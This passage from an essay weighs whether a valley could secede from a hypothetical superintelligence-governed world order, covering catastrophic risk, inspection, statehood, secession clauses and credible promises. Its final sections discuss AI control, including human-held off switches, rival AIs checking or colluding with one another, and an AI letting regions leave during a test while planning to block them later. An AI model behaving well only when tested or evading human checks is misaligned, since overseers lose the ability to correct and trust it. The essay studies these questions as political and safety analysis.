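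The last row is relevant to sovereign households. If a million individual objectors each took a garden out of the order, one of them would probably destroy the world, even though any given objector would almost certainly be harmless. Bostrom similarly argues that if enough people can each publish a dangerous discovery, somebody almost certainly will.

Supporters of the valley's independence could say that a one-in-a-million risk is trivial for each person who bears it. It is roughly the risk of dying on a 400-kilometre car journey, and nobody thinks that other people's right to drive depends on eliminating that risk. Every birth also carries a tiny chance of producing a mass murderer, yet that doesn't give anyone a right to forbid births.

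But unlike a car crash, a catastrophe that killed everyone would also prevent all future generations from existing. Even without counting them, 8,000 expected deaths is a lot to weigh against self-government for 140,000 people. However, the valley's independence might save some lives if the order failed. If there were a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakdown that killed everyone who depended on the order, and the valley survived, independence would save 200 expected lives. The survivors could also repopulate the world, which might matter more than those 200 lives.

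A right belongs to everyone who meets its conditions, so the order would have to consider the combined risk from every group that might use it. The order could limit that total. If people accepted a one-in-a-million risk from all exits together, a thousand valleys could each have a one-in-a-billion share, or eight expected deaths per valley. Refusing exit at that level of risk would be hard to justify unless the order held its own activities to a similar standard.

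The period the risk covers also matters. If each valley had a one-in-a-million risk of causing a catastrophe every year, a thousand independent valleys would together have nearly a 10% chance of causing one within a century.

### Who estimates the risk?

The order would know far more about dangerous technology than anyone else, but it might want people to stay. It could block an exit by calling the risk one in a hundred thousand instead of one in a million, which would raise the estimate of expected deaths from 8,000 to 80,000. Nobody could check the figure against experience, because that would take a very large number of exits. People in the valley would have the opposite bias and probably call the risk zero.

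Secrecy would make the problem worse. In Bostrom's story about easy nuclear bombs, the physicist Leo Szilard can't persuade his colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which spreads the secret further. The order might likewise know that some common material could be turned into a weapon, but be unable to say so safely. Even if it were honest, it would then have to ask people to trust it, which a dishonest ruler could also do.

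Some precautions would help. The order could announce the highest acceptable risk before any group applied, so that it couldn't adjust the limit for a particular applicant. It could also hold its own subjects' activities to the same limit. If it let a private laboratory run a one-in-a-million risk to develop a new perfume, it could hardly refuse the valley for the same risk. And a few people whom the valley trusted could examine the secret evidence and report only whether it was convincing. Some doubt would remain, because even they might depend on the AI to explain the evidence.

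For that reason, an estimate alone should not be enough to refuse exit. The order should at least have to describe the kind of harm it expects and show that no safer form of exit would prevent that harm.

### Does great risk override the right or cancel it?

If the valley's exit would endanger others and the order refuses to allow it, a choice theorist could say that the valley has a right to leave but that other people's safety overrides it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the remedial theorist a different answer. Nobody has a duty to stand by while a secession threatens massive violence, and without that duty there is no claim-right, so the valley has no right to leave in the first place.

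The encyclopedia also argues that Wellman is inconsistent. He holds that a group has no right to secede if its new state couldn't provide basic justice, so he can't say that an equally grave risk to outsiders merely overrides the right. A choice theorist could reply that a group meeting Wellman's conditions has only a pro tanto right, which great danger can defeat.

The valley would have to stay on either view, but the views differ about what the order would owe the people who live there. If they have a right to leave that safety overrides, the order should look for a less dangerous way to let them go, compensate them in the meantime, and reconsider when the danger passes. If they have no such right, the order has taken nothing that belonged to them and owes them none of this.

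Croatia offers another reason to prefer the first view, because much of the danger there came from people who were ready to fight over the secession. If their readiness to fight could cancel the right to secede, any ruler could keep a region by threatening a war, as in Angell and Huseby's example of the poisoned water. Whoever created the danger still has a duty to remove it if the danger only overrides the right.

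### Nozick and the price of safety

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick (1974) argues for compensation. He imagines a society without a state, in which most people hire the same agency to protect them. A few "independents" prefer to judge and punish wrongdoers themselves. Their methods might lead them to punish innocent people, so the agency may stop them from using those methods on its clients. But it must compensate them for the disadvantage, which it can do by protecting them too.

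The principle requires compensation only when the banned activity, though risky, is a normal and important part of life. If the law forbids someone with epilepsy to drive, for example, the people the ban protects should help pay for her taxis, but they would owe nothing to someone forbidden to play Russian roulette with strangers.

Governing your own community is more like driving than like Russian roulette, so if the order refused to let the valley go, it would owe the valley the closest safe substitute, probably a firm grant of self-government. If it let the valley leave but banned certain kinds of biology, it would owe the valley the medicines that the valley could not make because of the ban. If it banned powerful weapons, it would have to protect the valley from attack. If it banned building superintelligence, it would owe little compensation, at least to the present generation, since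 most of the valley's people don't want a superintelligence.

Warren (2026) argues in *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick's Attempt to Justify the State* that Nozick's case for the state "fails at every step". But the principle of compensation could be sound even if it can't justify a state.

Nozick's argument has a gap that matters more here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy* points out that he never considers what is owed to agencies that are reliable but haven't proved it. The valley might never harm anyone, yet be unable to prove this to a superintelligence that can imagine many ways for things to go wrong. It would then lose its independence because others were uncertain about it, despite having done nothing wrong, which suggests that the compensation should be generous.

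### Exit under inspection

A compromise would let the valley leave if it gave up the most dangerous technologies and accepted permanent inspection. If these conditions cut the risk from one in a million to one in a hundred million, one exit would cause 80 expected deaths instead of 8,000. A thousand exits would cause about 80,000, so even good inspection would not make an unlimited number of exits safe.

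Bostrom's argument supports inspecting a seceding community only to prevent catastrophes and suppress acts that nearly everyone condemns. It gives inspectors no authority over the river crossing, the schools or the harvest festival. But they might see all of these while looking for weapons, and inspectors from a benevolent order would find it hard to ignore a sick child whom the order could cure.

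Peterson and colleagues distinguish three approaches to monitoring. In the first, an authority watches everyone, which they think tends to lead to abuse. In the second, people can also watch the authority, which limits abuse but destroys privacy. They prefer the third, an automatic system that reveals nothing to any human unless it detects something on a list agreed beforehand. This would suit the valley best, provided its people could check what the system was set to detect. The valley's people might still object to relying on a machine, and would have to decide whether they disliked that more than staying in the order.

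Bostrom admits that a government could build a surveillance system for emergencies and a later government could use it for oppression. He suggests requiring permission from several independent parties before anyone can use it. The valley should be one of those parties, but it couldn't have an unlimited veto, because it could use one to hide a weapon.

### Has an inspected community really seceded?

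A country can be subject to international inspection and still be independent. Japan, a sovereign state, accepts inspection of its nuclear plants, but it agreed to this by treaty and may withdraw. Iraq is a closer comparison because the United Nations imposed weapons inspections on it after the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had little choice about them, but it remained a state with its own laws, courts and government.

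Who may change the terms matters more. Suppose the agreement bans mass-casualty weapons and superintelligence, and the order can add to the list only with the valley's consent. The valley then has final authority over everything else and has seceded in a meaningful sense, although not completely. If the order can add whatever it considers dangerous, the valley has only self-government, even if the agreement calls it secession. The order might start by restricting laboratories and eventually restrict how the valley uses its river.

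A completely closed list is risky too, because it can't include dangers that nobody has foreseen. Nobody could have listed nuclear weapons in 1900. The agreement could let the order suspend a newly discovered technology for a year while a panel of human judges, some of them chosen by the valley, decided whether to ban it. The valley would be less free than Norway was in 1905 because, unlike Norway then, it might be able to kill everyone on Earth.

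A permanent ban on superintelligence would protect the rest of the world from a rival, but it would also keep the valley's descendants permanently weaker than the order as a condition of their independence.

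## What is independence worth if no other sovereign exists?

A country can be far weaker than its neighbour and still be independent. San Marino has about 34,000 people and lies entirely inside Italy, which could easily occupy it. Italy has little reason to do so, and other governments would object if it did. If the AI-governed order took back a valley that had seceded, there might be no other governments to object.

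### Does secession need a second state?

A group can secede even if only one state exists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes classic secession, in which a group founds a new state and leaves the old one smaller, from irredentist secession, in which a group takes its territory into a neighbouring state. Only irredentist secession requires another state to exist already. The valley's people want to found a new state, and a nearby town could then vote to join it.

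Even after the valley left, the order could still seize it. The valley would therefore be independent only if independence doesn't require the strength to defend it. San Marino's example suggests that such strength isn't required.

International law agrees. The usual test of statehood comes from the International Conference of American States' *Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States* (1933), under which a state's rights do not depend on its power to enforce them. A state should have:

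- a permanent population
- a defined territory
- a government
- the capacity to enter into relations with other states

The valley could meet the first three conditions if its courts and police worked. The fourth requires only a capacity for relations with other states, and the order would itself be a state with which the valley could have relations, even if there were no others. None of the four conditions requires a government to be human.

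### Who would recognise the valley?

Lawyers disagree about what recognition does. On the declaratory theory, which the Montevideo Convention adopts, a state exists once it meets the criteria for statehood, and other states merely acknowledge the fact. On the constitutive theory, recognition by other states creates the state. Kumar (2024), in *Challenges Facing the Montevideo Convention on the Rights and Duties of States*, finds the Convention's criteria rigid and the international community's role controversial but vital. The Supreme Court of Canada took a middle position in the Quebec case, saying that a new state doesn't need recognition in theory but can hardly survive without it in practice.

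Under the constitutive theory, the order could prevent the valley from becoming a state by not recognising it. Oddly, the order would not be a state either, because no other state exists to recognise it. The declaratory theory makes more sense in this case.

Even so, the only government that could recognise the valley at first would be the one it had left. Transkei is an unhappy precedent. South Africa's apartheid government declared the territory independent in 1976, but no government outside South Africa recognised it, because the real purpose was to strip black South Africans of their citizenship. South Africa later did the same with three more territories. The four recognised one another, but this persuaded no other government to recognise them, and all four rejoined South Africa in 1994.

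The valley's case would be different because its people had voted to leave. But an order that wanted to be rid of an expensive or quarrelsome region could expel it and call that independence, and there would be no foreign government to refuse recognition.

### What other states provide

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, new states want recognition partly for favourable trade terms, international loans and an equal part in making international law. Other states can also shelter refugees, deter attacks and judge disputes. The valley would lose most of these benefits if it left alone, but would regain some if other communities left too.

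| What other states provide | If only the valley leaves | If other communities leave too |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | From the order alone | From one another as well |
| Trade | One supplier, the order | Some alternative suppliers |
| Refuge | Only in the order | A choice of human governments |
| Deterrence | None | Almost none |
| An outside judge | None | Judges from a third community, who could not enforce their rulings |

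Deterrence is the hardest benefit of having other sovereign states to replace. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition of other states drove the Iraqi army out within seven months. No coalition of small seceded territories could drive out a superintelligence.

Foreign states don't always protect a small country, though, especially one surrounded by a single neighbour. Lesotho, a member of the United Nations, lies entirely inside South Africa. In January 1986 South Africa blockaded it, and within three weeks the Lesotho army had overthrown the government. The valley would be worse off than most small states today, but perhaps not much worse than Lesotho was then.

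The first community to leave would therefore gain the least from independence. If the former state also left, the valley's dissidents could move somewhere other than the order, and the right to leave a country would start to have practical value again.

### The missing judge

If the valley accused the order of wronging it, the order would judge the accusation. It would also judge whether the valley had kept the terms of its departure, including any agreement on weapons inspections.

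Canada's Supreme Court avoided a similar role when it held that judges should not supervise negotiations over Quebec's independence. It reasoned that judges would lack the necessary information and that only political bargaining could reconcile the two sides' interests. Elected politicians would have to do the bargaining, and voters and foreign governments would judge how they behaved. Under the AI-governed order, neither voters nor foreign governments could hold the ruler to account.

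The Court also considered "effectivity", the idea that a secession can become lawful by succeeding. It accepted that a province might break away illegally, control its territory and eventually win legal status, much as a squatter may come to own land if the owner does nothing for long enough. But it denied that later acceptance would show that the province had a right to leave. Plenty of states, including the United States, were created by force and accepted afterwards. The valley could not follow their example, because a superintelligence would almost certainly notice its attempt to take control of the territory.

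A panel of human arbitrators might partly fill the gap. The valley and the order could each choose two members, and those four could agree on a fifth. The panel would have no way to enforce its decisions, but this is often true of international courts. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had acted unlawfully by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States refused to comply, but the ruling still established publicly who had broken the law.

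A well-meaning order might change course after such a ruling, particularly if it had made an honest mistake. An order that didn't care could ignore the panel, so the valley's independence would depend on the order's restraint.

### Kant and Arendt on a world state

Kant's fear of a universal despotism is a reason not to depend on a single power in this way. *Kant on the Despotic Danger of a World State* quotes a passage in which he admits that separate states are always at risk of war but still prefers them to a universal monarchy, which he expected to collapse eventually into anarchy. A superintelligence might be able to prevent that collapse, so the despotism might never end.

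In *Perpetual Peace*, Kant hoped for a peace that rested on a balance between vigorous competing powers rather than on the weakness of them all. The valley's secession would not create such a balance, because the order would remain just as dominant.

Kant may have objected less to common government than to one power imposing it. On the standard reading, he favoured a voluntary league of states and rejected a world federation. Kleingeld, in *Approaching Perpetual Peace*, argues instead that a world federation was Kant's ideal. If so, he would object less to an order that countries had joined freely than to one that had absorbed them. But a federation's members still govern themselves, whereas in an AI-governed order the AI would have the final say.

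Hannah Arendt's objection applies however a world government comes about. In an essay on Karl Jaspers, she argued that a single power with a monopoly of force over the Earth would end political life, even apart from the danger of tyranny. She thought politics depends on many peoples limiting one another, and that a citizen is always a citizen of one country among others.

One independent valley would do little to satisfy Arendt, since 200,000 people could not limit the order. But she also thought of politics as people arguing as equals about what to do and then acting on it together. Independence would let the valley's people do this in their own parliament, which they could not do before, even if the order could close that parliament tomorrow.

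### A right to leave in the founding rules

People who foresaw this insecurity could try to write a right to leave into the order's founding rules before the handover. Buchanan points out that such a clause may persuade hesitant parties to join when nobody knows how well the union will work. In Ethiopia, for example, the armed groups that overthrew the military government in 1991 agreed on a transitional charter that was mainly a peace accord, according to the *Ethiopia Country Report* by ICLA, a law institute at the University of Pretoria. The charter recognised ethnic groups' right to self-determination, including independence.

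A country that had doubts about AI rule would have to make the same demand before the handover, while its refusal to join still mattered.

*Constitutionalism and Secession* (Sunstein, 1991) argues that constitutions should not include a right to secede, although Sunstein thinks secession is often morally justified. In his view, a constitution settles some questions in advance so that people can govern themselves. If any region may leave, any ordinary dispute can turn into one about whether the union should survive, which makes compromise harder. Sunstein would prefer every region to give up the right. An oppressed region could still negotiate its departure or, if that failed, revolt.

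Sunstein's argument against a secession clause is serious for democracies, but it is much weaker under the order, which has no democratic politics at the top for such a clause to corrupt. People would also lose far more by giving up a legal right to leave the order than they would in a democracy, because nobody could successfully revolt against a superintelligence.

A secession clause could still do some harm. The order might answer every complaint by telling people they are free to leave, and stop trying to govern them better. People who love their home but dislike a policy would then have to choose between silence and secession.

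### How to write the clause

Buchanan replies to Sunstein that a constitution can make secession difficult without making it impossible. Amending the American constitution, for example, is so hard that nobody uses the threat of an amendment to win everyday arguments. Requiring large majorities and waiting periods could discourage hasty secessions in the same way.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Ethiopia as a country that has done this, but the text of its constitution is less demanding than the encyclopedia suggests. Article 39 of Ethiopia's *Constitution* gives every "Nation, Nationality and People" an unconditional right to secede, which takes effect as follows:

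1. Two thirds of the group's legislative council vote to secede.
2. The federal government holds a referendum within three years.
3. A simple majority votes in favour.
4. The federal government transfers its powers to the council.
5. The two sides divide their assets as the law prescribes.

Only the council needs a supermajority. The three years are a deadline for the government, which protects the group from delay. The House of the Federation decides any dispute. Every recognised people has at least one seat there, so the other peoples in effect judge the dispute, although they may have their own reasons to keep a region in the country.

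The Ethiopian procedure would help protect the valley against delay, but it relies on the federal government to hold the referendum and hand over power. The Soviet Union shows how a ruler can exploit that role. Its constitution guaranteed a right to secede but set out no procedure. Lithuania declared independence in March 1990, and in April the Soviet government passed a law requiring a two-thirds vote in a referendum and a transition of up to five years. Buchanan recommends hurdles of this kind, but here the government that wanted to prevent secession wrote them after the dispute had begun. The order's founders should therefore fix every hurdle in advance and not allow the order to change any of them alone.

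Canada's constitution has no secession clause. The Supreme Court derived the duty to negotiate from broader principles such as democracy, federalism and respect for minorities, and it left politicians to decide what counted as a clear majority. This ambiguity may be risky. Ginsburg (2019) found that when a constitution is ambiguous about secession, separatist movements gain support and the dispute becomes more violent, but the movements are no more likely to succeed. Under the order, ambiguity would probably cause less violence, since fighting would be hopeless, but it could still encourage people to spend decades on a campaign that the order never meant to let them win.

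A duty to negotiate also lets the stronger side prolong the talks indefinitely. Article 50 of the European Union's treaty prevents this by ending a departing country's membership after two years, even without an agreement, unless all parties agree to an extension. The order's founding rules could likewise let the valley leave on standard terms if talks failed. Tushnet (2025) observes in *E Uno Plures* that existing treaties offer "off-the-shelf" models for negotiations between the two sides of a separation. The founders could adapt old treaties on shared rivers and extradition for this purpose.

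### Could a superintelligence make a believable promise?

Even a well-written secession clause would be only a promise. Chen and Ordeshook (1994), in *Constitutional secession clauses*, used a three-player game to show that such a promise can still have effects. The game has two stable outcomes. In one, a disadvantaged region leaves a federation and the other members don't punish it. In the other, the region stays because they would punish it for leaving. A secession clause can help the members settle on the first outcome by giving each of them a reason to expect that the others will let the region go.

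This works only if several parties have to coordinate. Under the order, a single ruler would decide whether to punish the valley without needing to know what anyone else would do, so something besides the clause would have to make the promise believable.

Before handing over power, the founders might build an AI that would always honour the right to leave. Rost considers why a superintelligence would accept limits that it could overcome. It might value accepting them, but making sure of that would mean solving the alignment problem. It might be built so that it couldn't evade them, but nobody has shown how to do this for a superintelligence. Rost also allows that the AI might decide for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well. That would be a weak guarantee for the valley, since the order could lose the trust of 200,000 people with little effect on its ability to govern.

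The founders could test the AI by letting a few regions leave while humans were still able to switch it off. They would learn more if it interfered than if it didn't, because an AI that planned to block regions from leaving later would have good reason to let them go during the test.

An unbreakable promise might also be dangerous. Yudkowsky refused to write a bill of rights into his proposed AI because he expected to get some of the rights wrong. An AI that could never refuse an exit would have to release a community that was about to start a plague. But if the founders added an exception for grave danger, the order itself would probably interpret it.

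People have sometimes given a ruler enormous power and got it back. In 458 BC the Roman Senate appointed Cincinnatus dictator during a military crisis, and he resigned after sixteen days, although the law allowed him six months. Rost argues that this system worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had refused. None of this would be true of a superintelligence.

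A human council might hold an off switch instead. Rost warns that a formal power to override an AI is worthless if people can't use it in practice. Even a switch that worked might not protect the valley, because the council would be unlikely to shut down the government of 8 billion people over a wrong to 200,000. A threat of smaller penalties would be more believable. For example, the council might control the electricity to the machines that police the valley's border, and cut it if they crossed the border.

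Rost analyzes a single superintelligence but suggests that several systems with different goals might check one another. A secession clause could then work as Chen and Ordeshook describe, helping the systems agree to leave the valley alone and to resist any one of them that attacked it. The systems would also form a new version of Kant's balance of powers. But they could just as easily agree to keep everyone in, and if they were near-copies of one another, they might all make the same mistake.

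Human-held powers and rival AIs would protect the valley by putting some force outside the order's control. If that force could resist the order, the world would no longer have a single unchallengeable ruler. To make its promise enforceable, the order would therefore have to give up some of its supremacy. If it gave up none, people could only hope that its designers had made it trustworthy.

### If nothing makes the promise binding

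If none of these safeguards worked, the valley would still have its own parliament and courts, and the order would have acknowledged that it had no authority there. But the order could reverse all of this at any time, so the valley's people would still be dominated.

If the world order recognised a place's independence, the value of that recognition would depend on the order's character. A malevolent order would ignore it, but one that cared about people's rights would have a strong reason not to interfere there, even to save someone from drowning.

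Independence can also be worth having if it doesn't last. If the order had a 1% chance of taking the valley back each year, the valley would have about a 60% chance of staying independent for fifty years, long enough for two generations to grow up under self-government. The Baltic republics had only about 22 years of independence between the world wars, but those years gave them states to restore in 1991.
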